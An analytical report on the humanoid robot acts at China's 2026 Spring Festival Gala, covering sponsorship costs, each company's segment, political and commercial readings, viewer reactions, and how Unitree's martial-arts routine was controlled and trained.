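Some well-known robot makers decided the gala was not worth the money. UBTech, which had appeared four times, told Caixin that the cost was too high and that, as a listed company, it prioritized research and development. AgiBot, a Shanghai company, gave a similar explanation about its own budget.

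UBTech could probably have afforded a gala fee of 100 million yuan. Unitree's published comparison with its competitors implies that UBTech spent about 470 million yuan on selling in 2025, more than three times as much as Unitree. The fee would have taken about a fifth of that budget. UBTech therefore seems to have decided against paying more because it doubted the fee was worth it than because it lacked the money. As a listed company, it would also have had to explain any fall in profit to its shareholders.

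AgiBot staged its own show instead, which it called "the world's first robot-powered gala". On 8 February, eight days before the Spring Festival Gala, it streamed almost an hour of robots dancing, performing magic and acrobatics, acting in comedy sketches and lip-syncing ballads. Caixin's summary dates the show to 9 February. Aaj News' *Chinese robot makers ready for Lunar New Year entertainment spotlight* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reported that AgiBot used more than 200 robots, some of which sat in the audience and waved.

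An estimated 1.4 million people watched AgiBot's show on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and others watched on platforms such as Weibo and RedNote. CMG counted an audience of 677 million for the official gala, so a company that paid 100 million yuan to reach them would have paid about 0.15 yuan per person. At that rate, AgiBot's Douyin audience would have been worth only about 200,000 yuan, and a show with 200 robots very likely cost more.

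Most gala viewers will never buy a robot. Few families could afford Galbot's wheeled model, which sells for 699,700 yuan on the Chinese shopping site JD.com. Caixin describes the gala as a critical marketing opportunity for Noetix and MagicLab in particular, because they sell to consumers. A company that mainly supplies factories or laboratories has less use for a national audience, though it may still want officials and investors to see its machines.

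AgiBot also had less need of the gala to get political attention, because it had demonstrated two robots to Xi Jinping when he visited in April 2025. The state-run Securities Times reported that AgiBot had opted out of the gala to fund research, but the company did not respond to a request for comment, according to Aaj News. AgiBot had just put on an expensive variety show of its own, which casts some doubt on that explanation. EngineAI, a robot company in Shenzhen, also chose entertainment, holding a humanoid combat league on 10 February.

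Kang Yu, an executive at Shoucheng Holdings, which has invested in the performing companies Unitree and Noetix, conceded to Caixin that the fee to perform was high, but argued that an industry at such an early stage needs to be seen before business partners and consumers will trust it. Kang's view is not impartial, because Shoucheng stood to gain from the publicity. The argument is also stronger for the industry than for any one company, because AgiBot and UBTech could benefit from public interest in robots without paying for it.

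### What the gala did to Unitree's profit

Unitree is the only one of the four whose published accounts give any indication of the cost. In the first quarter of 2026 its revenue rose by 68 per cent to 423 million yuan, but its profit, excluding one-off items, fell by 53 per cent to 40 million. In its prospectus, Unitree attributed the fall mainly to higher research spending and a large rise in selling costs after it used "platforms such as" the gala to promote its brand. Yicai's *Chinese Robot Makers Soar as Unitree Closes In on USD619 Million IPO* (2026) also named the gala marketing as a cause.

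Unitree said its research spending rose by 38.3 million yuan but gave no figure for the gala. Its other figures allow a rough estimate. In 2025 the company's gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of making the robots, was about 60 per cent of revenue. At that margin, the extra revenue would have raised gross profit by about 103 million yuan compared with the first quarter of 2025. Operating profit fell by 59 million, so other costs must have risen by about 162 million. Research accounts for 38 million of that increase, which leaves about 124 million yuan for marketing, administration and everything else.

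That is enough to cover a gala fee of around 100 million yuan, but the estimate is sensitive to the margin. If Unitree's gross margin had slipped from 60 to 55 per cent in early 2026, about 103 million yuan would remain, which would also have to cover staff pay and other advertising. A fee nearer to Sixth Tone's lower figure of 60 million yuan would be easier to cover.

The comparison is fairly good because both first quarters included a gala. Unitree made more than twice as much profit in the Yang BOT quarter as in the other, on much lower sales.

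The damage did not last long. The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Unitree's first-half profit, again excluding one-off items, fell 19 per cent to 244 million yuan. With the first quarter subtracted, the second-quarter fall was only about 6 per cent. This is what one would expect if the company had paid a large one-off marketing bill at the start of the year, though research spending kept rising.

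### Propaganda, advertising or both

The companies used the gala as advertising. Unitree recorded its gala promotion as a selling cost. MagicLab puts its partner title at the top of a web page that presents four of its robots, each with a claim to be a world first. It calls one of them, the MagicBot Z1, "the world's first electric-drive backflip robot". Unitree says that its H1 performed the first standing backflip by an electrically driven humanoid in early 2024. CMG gave both companies a partner title, so customers cannot use the title to decide which claim to believe.

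The same acts carried a political message for the state, since CMG's job includes promoting Party policies, including those on embodied intelligence. Xinhua called the robots' part in the gala a "high-stakes national showcase". Liu, the Fudan researcher, called it a signal of China's strategy for the humanoid industry.

Unitree said in its prospectus that it had promoted itself at the gala both in response to public interest in the progress of China's humanoid robots and to strengthen its brand.

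CMG probably chose to feature robots for political and artistic reasons, while the fee helped determine which companies' robots appeared. CMG had been putting robots on stage since 2016, apparently without charging their makers directly. It began to charge only after Yang BOT had shown companies how valuable a few minutes in the show could be.

CMG vetted each company, but willingness to pay also narrowed the field. The four partners were those that passed CMG's checks and accepted its terms, not necessarily the four best robot makers in China. UBTech, the first company to bring robots to the gala, stayed away because of the price, which viewers could not have known from the line-up.

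## What the 2026 broadcast showed and what it told viewers at home

Robots from the four partner companies appeared in at least seven parts of the 2026 gala, five in the main Beijing programme and two at outside venues.

| Part of the show | Company | Robots | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | MagicLab | MagicBot Gen1 and Z1 | Studio |
| Song, "Smart Manufacturing Future" | MagicLab | Six Z1s and two Gen1s | Studio |
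| Sketch, "Grandma's Favorite" | Noetix | Four walking robots and a robot double of the actress | Studio, with recorded voices |
| Martial arts, Wu BOT | Unitree | "Over a dozen" or "dozens" of humanoids | Studio |
| Short film, "The Night I Remember Most" | Galbot | A humanoid nicknamed Xiao Gai | Recorded |
| Yiwu venue | Unitree | An H2 as the Monkey King | Outside venue |
| Yibin venue | MagicLab | More than 100 robot dogs as pandas | Outside venue |

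MagicLab appeared first, according to TechNode (2026) and Huanqiu, the website of the Global Times. Xinhua also credits the company with the "coveted opening act", although its article begins with Unitree "leading the charge". Reuters' *China's Spring Festival Gala features humanoid robots* places Wu BOT among the first three sketches, all of which prominently featured humanoids. The order of the other acts is less certain, because newspapers such as the Zhoushan Evening News previewed the programme by theme.

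The gala is a live programme, and CGTN's *2025 vs. 2026* (2026) calls the martial arts formation a "live showcase". Galbot's film was not live, and it is unclear whether the segments from Yiwu and Yibin were.

### A song about manufacturing

In the opening, the Gen1 waved to the audience and the Z1 performed a "Thomas 360", a spin that shares its name with a gymnastics move in which the legs swing in a circle around the hands. MagicLab said no humanoid of similar size had done it before.

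Later in the show, MagicLab's robots danced with four pop singers to 智造未来. Gasgoo's *2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026) translates the title as "Smart Manufacturing Future", while some other English-language reports call it "We Are Made in China". *春晚带热机器人消费市场 多家企业公布2026年目标* (Zheng, 2026) puts the number of robots at eight, but Xinhua mentions only six, probably the Z1s.

This act named its subject more openly than any other robot act. The first two characters of the title, 智造 (zhizao), mean roughly "intelligent making" and sound exactly like 制造, the ordinary word for manufacturing. Before the broadcast, the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News (2026) described the song as an expression of pride in China's move from manufacturing to intelligent making. The staging also included drones, virtual reality and BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. Robots danced behind the singers, so even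 viewers who knew nothing about industrial policy could understand that China now makes clever machines.

The gala also honoured human workers with a short musical, in which young champions from the WorldSkills competition for skilled trades performed on the theme that every trade produces its masters. The programme therefore featured both humanoids and the kind of workers they may one day compete with, whether or not the producers planned that balance.

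### The grandmother and her double

Cai Ming, a comic actress, played a robot at the gala in 1996. Thirty years later she and Wang Tianfang acted with real ones in "Grandma's Favorite". The sketch lasted about 12 minutes and was the first spoken act at the gala to include humanoids, according to Chen and colleagues.

Noetix supplied Bumi, N2 and E1 robots and a lifelike double of Cai. The N2 did a backflip and a sideways flip, the E1 craned its neck at the actors, and Bumi misbehaved like a small child. According to TechNode, the stage area was only 12 square metres.

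Noetix built the double in 30 days, according to Xinhua. Xinmin Evening News explained after the show that motors moved the double's mouth to match the words, and that the mouth went crooked if they missed their positions. Cai recorded every line for the robot "grandsons" herself, so the audience heard her voice, not an AI voice. She also brought back her make-up artist from 30 years earlier to work on her face and the double's.

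Xinhua concluded that the sketch affirmed "the irreplaceable value of human warmth and connection". That message suits New Year's Eve, when many viewers are sitting with their own grandparents. But the sketch was also an advertisement for companion robots. Chen and colleagues treat it as a picture of humanoids in elder care, which cannot yet run a household but can already offer basic emotional company. Even without replacing a grandmother's family, a robot companion could make it easier for them to visit less often.

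Much of the robots' charm came from people. Bumi had Cai's voice, and Noetix based the robot's movements on recordings of real children.

The sketch was one of only six spoken acts, down from 17 in 1983, according to *No Cross-talk for the First Time in 43 Years!* (Li, Yang and Yu, 2026). The 2026 gala was the first without cross-talk, a traditional form of comic dialogue. This fits the Jamestown Foundation's argument that the gala has moved away from such dialogues, though it does not mean that robots replaced them. Some of the remaining comedy showed technology in a bad light, such as "You'll Like It", in which a young couple could not stop scrolling on their phones.

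### Kung fu with children

In Wu BOT, Unitree's G1 and H2 humanoids performed with pupils of the Tagou martial arts school, which is associated with the Shaolin Temple in Henan province. The robots ran on stage, fought with swords, poles and nunchucks, vaulted, did backflips and imitated the stagger of drunken boxing. They also sparred with the children, both sides using staffs.

Sources differ on how many robots performed. *Martial arts show at CMG Gala showcases China's cutting-edge robotic technologies* (2026), from CMG's video news service CCTV+, gives "dozens", as did a Unitree technician who spoke to the Global Times. Reuters wrote "over a dozen". Both can be true, because "over a dozen" has no upper limit and Reuters may have counted only the robots in one shot. Yang BOT had 16 robots in 2025, so "dozens" would be a clear increase, but "over a dozen" could mean no increase.

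Kung fu made the robots look Chinese as well as modern. Motors, sensors and control software have no obvious nationality, but most viewers have known Shaolin moves from films since childhood and associate them with China. Liu, the Fudan researcher, argues that combining martial arts with technology gave physical form to "new quality productive forces", the Chinese leadership's phrase for growth driven by advanced technology. Yang BOT had used a folk dance in much the same way. A Unitree picture in Dao Insights' *Humanoid robots lead the show at China’s Spring Festival Gala* also shows the robots forming the character for horse, the animal of the new year.

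In its account of the rehearsals, CMG also presents the children as the robots' teachers, crediting the young martial artists with helping the robots learn the moves and perform them more smoothly and precisely. This portrays the robots as inheriting a tradition from people rather than competing with them for it.

The children's presence also suggested that the robots were safe, since few parents would expect a broadcaster to let a child spar with a dangerous machine on live television. Reuters noted that the weapons came close to the young performers. CMG reported that engineers had put soft padding on the robots' limbs to protect the children and reduce the impact on the stage. One pupil, Fu Liyuan, first watched a robot from a distance, then performed in time with it from a little way off, and only later moved close.

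These precautions were sensible, but they limit what the act can show about safety elsewhere. Fu had rehearsed with the robot and knew its next move. In a kitchen, a robot may have to move around a toddler who can't predict what it will do, without a rehearsed path to follow.

### Household tasks on film

Galbot's robot appeared in "The Night I Remember Most" with the comic actors Shen Teng and Ma Li. Ma introduces the robot to Shen as a "buddy" called Xiao Gai. It can roll walnuts in its left hand while handing over water with its right. It also folds clothes, skewers sausages, picks up broken glass and fetches goods from a shelf like a shop assistant.

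Xinhua's English article describes the robot as "delicately cracking walnuts", but this is probably a mistranslation. The Chinese reports use the verb for rolling a pair of walnuts in the palm, an old pastime in China, and a Galbot executive told the Global Times that one challenge was to avoid dropping and breaking them. Rolling walnuts is harder than cracking them because the fingers have to keep shifting their grip on two uneven objects. It also added a traditional element to a film about housework.

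For the film, Galbot's engineers gave the robot an upper body with human proportions, which they hoped would make it more likeable, and hands with 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. The film advertised the robot's everyday usefulness, but the company's founder, Wang He, acknowledged in CCTV+'s *AI-embodied humanoid robot debuts on, off stage at Spring Festival Gala* (2026) that such hands far exceed what current commercial jobs need, since simple clamps or suction cups are often enough.

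Wang says the robot acted without pre-recorded movements or remote control, but a director can cut failed attempts from a film, and the walnuts appear in only one or two shots. The gala's directors also wanted the robot to spin a pen but dropped the idea because it did not suit the programme.

Galbot's robot also handed snacks and drinks to performers and audience members at the entrance to the hall that night. This was closer to the company's real business than the film was, since Galbot uses its robots as shop assistants.

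### The Monkey King and the pandas

At the Yiwu venue, in Zhejiang province, Unitree's H2 descended as the Monkey King, the hero of the classic novel *Journey to the West*. A CGTN caption places this robot in Beijing, but the Global Times and Xinmin Evening News put it in Yiwu. A Unitree representative told the Global Times that the idea was to suggest possibilities for robots beyond work and daily life.

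MagicLab's robot dogs performed as giant pandas in Yibin, Sichuan, the province best known for the animals. With more than 100 machines, this was probably the largest robot act of the night. *Humanoid robots steal show at festival gala* (Cheng, 2026) reports that people still talked most about Unitree's performance, so what the robots did seems to have mattered more than how many there were.

### What the producers said they wanted

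CMG said little about industry when it presented the programme on 4 February. The gala's official theme was "joy, auspiciousness and jubilance", and CMG promoted the show as "the People's Gala", according to CGTN's *CMG holds press conference on 2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026).

Yu Lei, the chief director, told CMG's video service that the embodied-robot industry had been very active over the past year and that she wanted to take advantage of the trend. She hoped the show would "mark the beginning of a new era of scientific innovation" at the gala.

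In an interview with CCTV News, Yu compared Wu BOT to the next episode of a serial. The two titles were meant to show viewers that it continued Yang BOT, and to let them feel how far the robot industry had advanced in a year. The director therefore intended the favorable comparison with 2025.

Yu also talked about the robots as performers, saying that viewers do not realise how hard it is for them to enter on time, stand in the right place and pick up a line quickly enough. She did not mention industrial policy or rivalry with other countries in either interview.

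Xinhua went much further, calling the gala a "powerful statement" that China's technological attention had shifted to robotics and describing robots and AI as the new engine of "new quality productive forces". It also wrote that the performances had turned jargon such as "embodied AI" into a "visceral, national experience". The article was in English, so most viewers at home will not have read it.

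For Chinese readers, Xinmin Evening News made a similar argument in softer language, writing that the gala did not need loud proclamations because its details conveyed a quiet confidence in Chinese technology. It also quoted Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, who hopes that robots will take on more dangerous and heavy work and raise living standards. The newspaper called the few minutes on stage a rehearsal for such uses, a generous description given that the robots performed flips and nunchuck moves.

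CGTN said that "the message was clear" and that a new era in Chinese humanoid robotics had arrived. It credited all four companies with "flawless martial arts routines", although only Unitree's robots performed martial arts. The mistake makes four quite different products look like a single national achievement.

### How others interpreted it

Outside commentators mostly saw the same political message but described it more bluntly. Reuters' *Humanoid Robots Spotlighted in China's Big New Year's TV Gala* (2026) presented the show as a display of industrial policy and of Beijing's push to dominate humanoid robots. Dao Insights, a site about Chinese consumers and marketing, called it "a projection of prowess". Both descriptions are close to Xinhua's, though neither comes from Yu. The timing also supports them, since the show aired just before the legislature took up the new Five-Year Plan.

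Liu Shaoshan, who heads an embodied-intelligence centre at a Shenzhen research institute, told the Global Times that having several companies on one stage showed the strength of the whole industry, not just of a single firm.

Guiyang Daily (2026), a city newspaper, gave the most commercial interpretation. Five days before the broadcast, it compared a place at the gala to a "product launch" for the entire nation. It argued that robot makers have to compete on brand recognition as their technology becomes more alike.

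In its reports on Wu BOT and Galbot's film, CMG did not mention that the companies had reportedly paid for their places in the show, though it had announced them as partners beforehand.

### How viewers reacted

Much of the visible reaction was enthusiastic. Xinmin Evening News collected trending comments, including one that praised the robots' kung fu in slang meaning roughly "absolutely smashed it" and others that called the show thrilling or ahead of its time. A hashtag that translates as "robots have fully invaded the Spring Festival Gala" was among the top searches on Weibo, a Chinese social network.

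However, "invaded" can be a joke or a complaint, and a hashtag's ranking does not show which its users meant. Gasgoo and Huanqiu both reported that viewers asked whether this was "the robots' gala", which is similarly ambiguous. Huanqiu treated the remark as a joke, but some of those viewers may simply have wanted more songs.

Chinese news outlets had little reason to collect open complaints about advertising, and such complaints are hard to find in their coverage. The closest example among Xinmin's comments is a joke that the robots were dancing a candlestick chart, which investors use to follow share prices. At least some viewers evidently noticed the financial interests behind the performance.

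Two sources give better evidence of how much attention the robots drew, though neither measures approval. Li and colleagues made a word cloud of social media posts about the gala, in which "robot" and "technology" were relatively prominent, but less so than "songs" and "dance". "Wu BOT" and "Cai Ming" also appeared. This suggests that robots were a major topic but didn't displace the gala's usual attractions. CMG's own figure of about a fifth of "total attention" for AI and humanoid robots is compatible with that.

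The shopping site JD.com provides the other measure. From New Year's Eve to the fifth day of the new year, the number of users searching for "robot" grew 25-fold compared with a year earlier, and visitors to robot products rose more than fourfold, according to Zheng. This is a strict comparison, because the 2025 holiday had also followed a robot performance, Yang BOT. But JD.com put robots from the gala on sale at ten o'clock on New Year's Eve with limited-time discounts, so its promotion must account for some of the traffic. Without the number of searches in 2025, it is also hard to tell from the growth rate how many people were interested.

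Some people went to see the robots in person. Xinhua reporters Gong, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found that many visitors to a technology-themed temple fair in Beijing's Haidian district headed straight for the humanoids. A man named Wen told them he had never expected to see the same robot dances shown on television so close to home. His delight was probably genuine, but visitors to a technology fair are not representative of the gala's audience.

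There is less evidence that viewers worried about the robots. Liu wrote that the show had aroused "public anxiety about human‑robot relations" and called it a social experiment that previewed the cultural effects of automation, but he gave no figures and did not specifically mention jobs. Given the weak job market, some viewers probably thought about their own work as they watched, but no published survey seems to show how many.

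## How the martial arts routine was controlled and what it proves

Unitree called Wu BOT "the world's first fully autonomous humanoid robot cluster martial arts performance" in *Kung Fu Meets Spring* (2026), a press release from the day after the gala. As far as the published accounts show, the robots kept their balance and found their places without help. But people had set the choreography in advance, and Unitree had mapped the stage before the first rehearsal.

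### From a stage map to a single button

Unitree's engineers began preparing in November 2025, according to Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves*, which draws on a technical blog post by the company. CCTV+ reported that they scanned the 600-square-metre stage and built a 3D model of it more than a month before the first rehearsal.

During the act, each robot used LiDAR to find its position in that model. The Yang BOT robots had done the same, but they mostly walked. During a flip, the sensor turns over with the robot, and the software can lose track of the robot's position.

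Unitree therefore combined the LiDAR data with readings from the robot's own body hundreds of times a second. Sensors for joint angles, rotation and acceleration let the software estimate how far the robot has moved while the laser measurements are poor. Small errors in this estimate add up, and the LiDAR corrects them after the landing. Unitree has published open-source mapping code that combines one of its LiDAR units with a built-in motion sensor, but it is unknown whether the gala software was based on it.

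Without such corrections, a robot that landed three centimetres off its mark in each of 20 moves could end up 60 centimetres out of place, far enough to hit a neighbour or a child.

The positions also help the cluster-control system, which schedules the robots' movements and starts them all when an operator presses one button. Wang Qixin, Unitree's chief marketing officer, told CMG's video service that too many electronic devices in the hall would interfere with the robots' signals, and that the company had run many tests to deal with this.

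Published figures for the routine's timing differ, probably because they describe different things. Live Science reported synchronisation to the millisecond, Unitree founder Wang Xingxing told CMG that every movement was timed to a hundredth of a second, and CGTN gave an accuracy of a tenth of a second.

| Reported timing | What it describes | Distance covered in that time at 4 metres per second | Source |
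|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of a second | Coordination between robots | 4 millimetres | Live Science |
| A hundredth of a second | Movements in the choreography | 4 centimetres | CCTV+ |
| A tenth of a second | Match with the music and human performers | 40 centimetres | CGTN |

A computer can easily time its commands to within a millisecond, but a heavy robot's foot may still land late. The tenth-of-a-second figure is therefore probably the best guide to the timing the audience saw.

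The last part of the system is the controller on each robot, a neural network that turns sensor readings into commands for the joints. Live Science describes two pre-trained models, one for stunts and one for running quickly to a target position. Unitree says it fine-tuned its models so that robots could correct their position while performing a move. A robot that had drifted could then return to its mark without waiting for a pause.

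### Faster, higher and with stronger motors

Unitree reports a top formation speed of 4 metres per second, a launched flip more than 3 metres high, and seven and a half turns of an Airflare, a breakdancing spin on the hands. It also claims the first continuous single-leg flips, the first two-step backflip off a wall and the first continuous freestyle vaulting over tables. The company did not list earlier attempts by other robots, and some of the categories are so narrow that few rivals are likely to have tried them.

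The speed of four metres per second, a good running pace for a person, is at least consistent with another of Unitree's statements. Wang Xingxing said the robots moved roughly five to ten times faster than in 2025, which implies that Yang BOT moved at 0.4 to 0.8 metres per second, a slow walk.

Customised launchers threw the robots into the air for the flip, so its height is weak evidence of how high they can jump by themselves. CGTN gives the height as 2 to 3 metres in one paragraph and more than 3 in another. It is also unclear whether Unitree measured to the top of the robot or how far its body rose, which makes a big difference for a machine 1.3 metres tall.

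The robot still had to turn at the right rate and survive the landing. A 35-kilogram robot that drops 2 metres hits the floor at about 6.3 metres per second, and its legs have to absorb nearly 700 joules in a fraction of a second.

Some of the improvement since Yang BOT came from hardware. Unitree added soft padding, increased the power of the main joint motors, strengthened the limbs and fitted new hands that could hold and switch weapons. Wan Shanlin, of Unitree's marketing department, pointed to a move in which the left hand holds a stick steady while the right hand grabs, straightens and grips it within one second.

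In the scenes where people pulled on the robots' weapons, the robots used what CGTN calls "compliant control", which lets a joint give way a little under an outside force while the hand keeps its grip. These scenes involved some uncertainty because a child never pulls on a staff in exactly the same way twice.

### How a robot learns a kick

Unitree does not appear to have published the controller it used at the gala. The closest published controller is probably the one in *OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which was tested on a Unitree G1. Wang Xingxing was a co-author, and the work came partly from a joint laboratory of Unitree and a Beijing research institute, but *OmniXtreme* does not present the controller as the gala system.

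Like most recent work on acrobatic humanoids, it uses motion tracking. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026), a paper about teaching a G1 a Japanese festival dance, describes this as the standard method. It has four steps:

1. Researchers record a person on video or with motion-capture equipment.
2. Software adapts the movement to the robot's proportions and joints.
3. A simulated robot attempts the movement many times, and a learning algorithm reinforces the actions that earn the most reward.
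4. Researchers transfer the trained controller to the real robot.

The reward measures how closely the robot follows the recording. Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, use terms of this form:

r = exp(−e² / σ²)

Here e² is the average squared error across the tracked parts of the body, and σ is a tolerance the researchers choose. They add together one term each for position, orientation, speed and rotation, then subtract penalties for jerky commands, pushing a joint to its limit and body parts hitting each other.

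If the tolerance is 0.3 metres and every tracked part is 0.1 metres out of place, the position term is exp(−0.01 / 0.09), or about 0.89 out of a possible 1. The term falls to 0.37 if the error grows to 0.3 metres, and to 0.02 at 0.6 metres. A robot that is already close to the recording can therefore move a foot slightly to stay upright and lose little reward. If it falls, the attempt ends and it gets no more reward.

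The same formula causes trouble early in training, when errors are large. With a tolerance of 0.3 metres, cutting the error from 0.6 to 0.5 metres raises the reward only from 0.02 to 0.06, so the algorithm gets little indication that the robot has improved. With a tolerance of 0.6 metres, the same improvement raises it from 0.37 to 0.50. *KungfuBot* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore adjusts the tolerance during training according to the robot's current error, and reports much lower tracking errors than earlier methods. Its project page shows a real G1 performing jump kicks, roundhouse kicks, a 360-degree spin and tai chi.

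Jumps caused a different problem in *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). The simulated robot failed so often at first that it learned to stay on the ground to avoid the penalties for a bad landing. The researchers then let it stray up to 1.5 metres from the recording before ending an attempt, and gradually reduced this limit to 0.3 metres. They also started attempts at random points in the movement, so that the robot could practise landing before it had learned to take off.

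Because some passages of a long routine are harder than others, Liao and colleagues divided routines into one-second segments and made the robot practise most often where it failed most often. With this method, the robot completed three long dance and fighting sequences in simulation within 10,000 rounds of training. Without it, the robot still failed all three after 30,000 rounds, at points such as a cartwheel or a spinning jump.

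On the real robot, the controller follows the recording while responding to how the robot is actually moving. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) describes a typical arrangement for a G1. The learned controller sets new target angles for the joints 50 times a second, and a simpler controller drives the motors 500 times a second. For the knee, the simpler controller calculates the torque as 300 times the distance from the target angle minus 6 times the joint's speed. A motionless knee 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) from its target therefore gets a torque of 30 newton-metres. If someone pushes the robot, the learned controller sets different targets than it would have otherwise, even though the recording is the same.

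Motion tracking no longer needs a large laboratory. *From Festival Video to the Stage* reports training the complete dance on one consumer graphics card, over eleven versions of the controller. However, flips allow much less error than a festival dance, and a live television performance with many robots requires all of them to succeed at the same moment.

### Why a good simulation is not enough

A simulator never matches the real world exactly. The floor may be more slippery than expected, a motor may respond late, or a battery may sit slightly off-centre. Researchers therefore vary these conditions from one simulated attempt to the next, a technique called domain randomisation, so that the controller cannot depend on any single combination.

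Wang and colleagues varied the floor's grip roughly fivefold and delayed commands by up to 15 milliseconds. They also pushed the simulated robot every one to three seconds, changing its horizontal speed by up to half a metre per second. In a second stage of training, they increased several of these disturbances by up to half and added centimetre-high steps to the floor.

Too much variation in training makes a robot overcautious, because movements that are safe on every possible floor are rarely athletic. Liao and colleagues therefore varied only floor friction, joint calibration and the torso's centre of mass, and added random pushes. With the same training settings throughout, their G1 performed two cartwheels in a row and full-turn jumps.

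Gao and colleagues instead corrected the simulator with data from real robots. They recorded a G1's movements, replayed its commands in simulation and trained a second model to compensate for the differences. They then retrained the original controller in the corrected simulator. The controller's average position error fell from 61 to 50 millimetres for a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimetres for a basketball celebration that was not in the correction model's training data.

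The motors overheated quickly during data collection, and two G1s broke. The researchers would have needed more than 400 clips to correct the whole body, so they corrected only the ankles, using 100. Unitree, which makes the robots, can presumably replace broken ones more easily than a university can. According to CGTN, Unitree ran hundreds of millions of simulated tests for the launched flip before fine-tuning the move on real robots.

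Landings are also difficult electrically, because a motor that brakes a falling body feeds power back into the system, which can trigger a protective shutdown. Wang and colleagues' G1 performed acrobatic moves reliably only after they added a penalty for heavy braking, mainly at the knees. They counted an attempt as successful if the robot finished without human help or a safety shutdown.

| Type of movement | Different movements | Attempts on a real G1 | Success rate |
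|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | 7 | 55 | 96% |
| Handsprings | 5 | 35 | 89% |
| Acrobatics | 4 | 15 | 80% |
| Breakdancing | 5 | 22 | 86% |
| Martial arts | 3 | 30 | 93% |
| Total | 24 | 157 | 91% |

These are strong results for a single controller, but they would not be good enough for the gala. If 16 robots each attempted one move with a 93 per cent chance of success, and their failures were independent, all 16 would succeed only about a third of the time. For a 90 per cent chance that all 16 would complete ten moves each, every move would have to succeed more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

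The gala robots had an easier task in one respect, because they repeated a single routine on a known floor. Unitree could tune the controllers for that routine and drop moves that kept failing. A clean performance by many robots is therefore good evidence of reliability under those conditions. Figures for falls and breakdowns in rehearsal would be better evidence, but Unitree has not released any.

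### Getting up after a fall

Researchers usually end a training attempt when the robot falls. This avoids wasting time on a failed kick, but the robot never practises getting up, so they have to train recovery separately. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes controllers that learned in simulation to get a G1 off the ground. The simulator calculated the physics 1,000 times a second because many parts of a fallen robot's body touch the floor at once.

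Liao and colleagues trained a G1 on recordings of people falling and getting up. It still failed occasionally because the software that estimated its position assumed that only the ends of its limbs touched the ground. For some of these movements, they used LiDAR to correct the estimate, as Unitree did at the gala. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) combines martial arts and recovery from falls in one system.

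A robot that fell during the gala would have had to stand up, skip part of the routine, and run to its new place, because the music and the other robots would have carried on without it. Unitree did not say in its press release whether its robots could do this.

### What "fully autonomous" means

The description is fair if it means that nobody steered the individual robots, but the movements alone cannot prove this. In *Extreme-RGMT* (2026), one controller made a G1 perform backflips and aerial cartwheels from stored recordings, and flips by following a person in a motion-capture suit live. A television audience could not tell which method a robot was using. For Wu BOT, stored movements are much more likely, since Unitree had months to prepare a routine that had to fit a fixed piece of music.

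| Decision | Who or what decided | When |
|---|---|---|
| Moves, music and roles | People, probably with planning software | Before the show |
| Start of the act | An operator with one button | On the night |
| Paths between formations | Cluster-control software | In advance, with live coordination according to Unitree |
| The robot's position on stage | Software using LiDAR and body sensors | During the act |
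| Joint movements for balance and grip | The controller on each robot | During the act |

A driverless metro train is autonomous in a similar way. It controls its speed and stops at the right place, but people set its route and timetable.

Live Science repeated "fully autonomous" as fact and reported that Unitree had automated everything from AI choreography planning to live coordination. The planning probably mostly meant working out routes between formations. Lian Yingying, a Unitree employee, told CMG that each move had been "meticulously refined" to fit the music and the human performers, which sounds like work done by people. Even if software had composed the whole routine, the robots would still have carried out a finished plan during the show.

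Unitree had made almost the same claim about Yang BOT in 2025. Both acts combined fixed choreography with live balance and LiDAR positioning. The 2026 robots were much faster and could correct their position mid-move, but they improved on the earlier system without gaining a new kind of autonomy. CGTN's contrast between the old pre-programmed "puppets" and the new autonomous machines is therefore misleading.

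### What would change outside the studio

Wu BOT is good evidence that Unitree's robots are agile and that the company can coordinate many of them at speed, next to people. It showed a much better "cerebellum", in the terms of MIIT's 2023 policy. Similarly, *China 5* (2026), a newsletter from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, attributes the performances largely to progress in movement control rather than breakthroughs in general reasoning.

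The robots did not have to choose a goal, deal with an unfamiliar object or navigate an unmapped place. Liu, the Fudan researcher, calls the stage a controlled environment and sees an engineering gap between it and open settings.

CGTN is more optimistic, arguing that vaulting over tables showed an ability to judge obstacles that would also help robots stack shelves, climb stairs and move through tight spaces. But the tables were part of a rehearsed routine on a stage that Unitree had modelled. In a warehouse, a worker may leave a trolley in the aisle, and the robot would have to notice it and then decide whether to wait, go round it or move it. Better balance would help only with carrying out that decision.

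Wang Xingxing made a more modest argument to CMG that is easier to accept: intelligent robots must first be able to move, and performing makes them more stable for useful work. A factory robot needs to stay upright when someone bumps into it, however well it can plan. Cluster control could also be useful wherever several robots share a floor, although a warehouse would need to change the robots' schedules as orders came in.

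Liao and colleagues built a second controller for the G1 that could combine learned movements to reach a chosen point or avoid an obstacle, without new training for each task. This is closer to everyday work than a fixed routine. But the controller ran on a separate computer and got information about the surroundings from motion-capture equipment in the laboratory, which few homes or factories have.

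Galbot's film at the gala dealt more directly with these missing abilities. Galbot's founder, Wang He, contrasted the robot with "traditional dance robots" and said that its AI model, AstraBrain, let it understand its surroundings and human instructions. To skewer a sausage, the robot had to grip a clip and then use it to pick up the sausage, according to CCTV+. A small error in gripping the clip would change the angle of every later step, so fixed movements would probably fail unless someone placed each object very precisely.

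However, an edited film is weaker evidence than a stage act like Wu BOT. Galbot had also sped up the robot's training in these skills for the gala, so the tasks were not new to it. A stronger test would let outsiders choose the objects and place them in an unfamiliar room, and would count every failure. Neither company did this at the gala.

### The H2-X loses part of a leg

Eight months after the gala, one of Unitree's newest robots fell in front of a live audience. The company had unveiled the H2-X, which it calls the "Kung Fu Legend Guardian", on 21 October 2026. *Unitree unveils H2-X 'Kung Fu Legend Guardian'* (Global Times, 2026) describes a launch video in which the robot shielded a person from an attack and lifted the front of a car. The robot also kicked in a car door and flipped from a platform about 4 metres high. Unitree intends it for security and emergency rescue.

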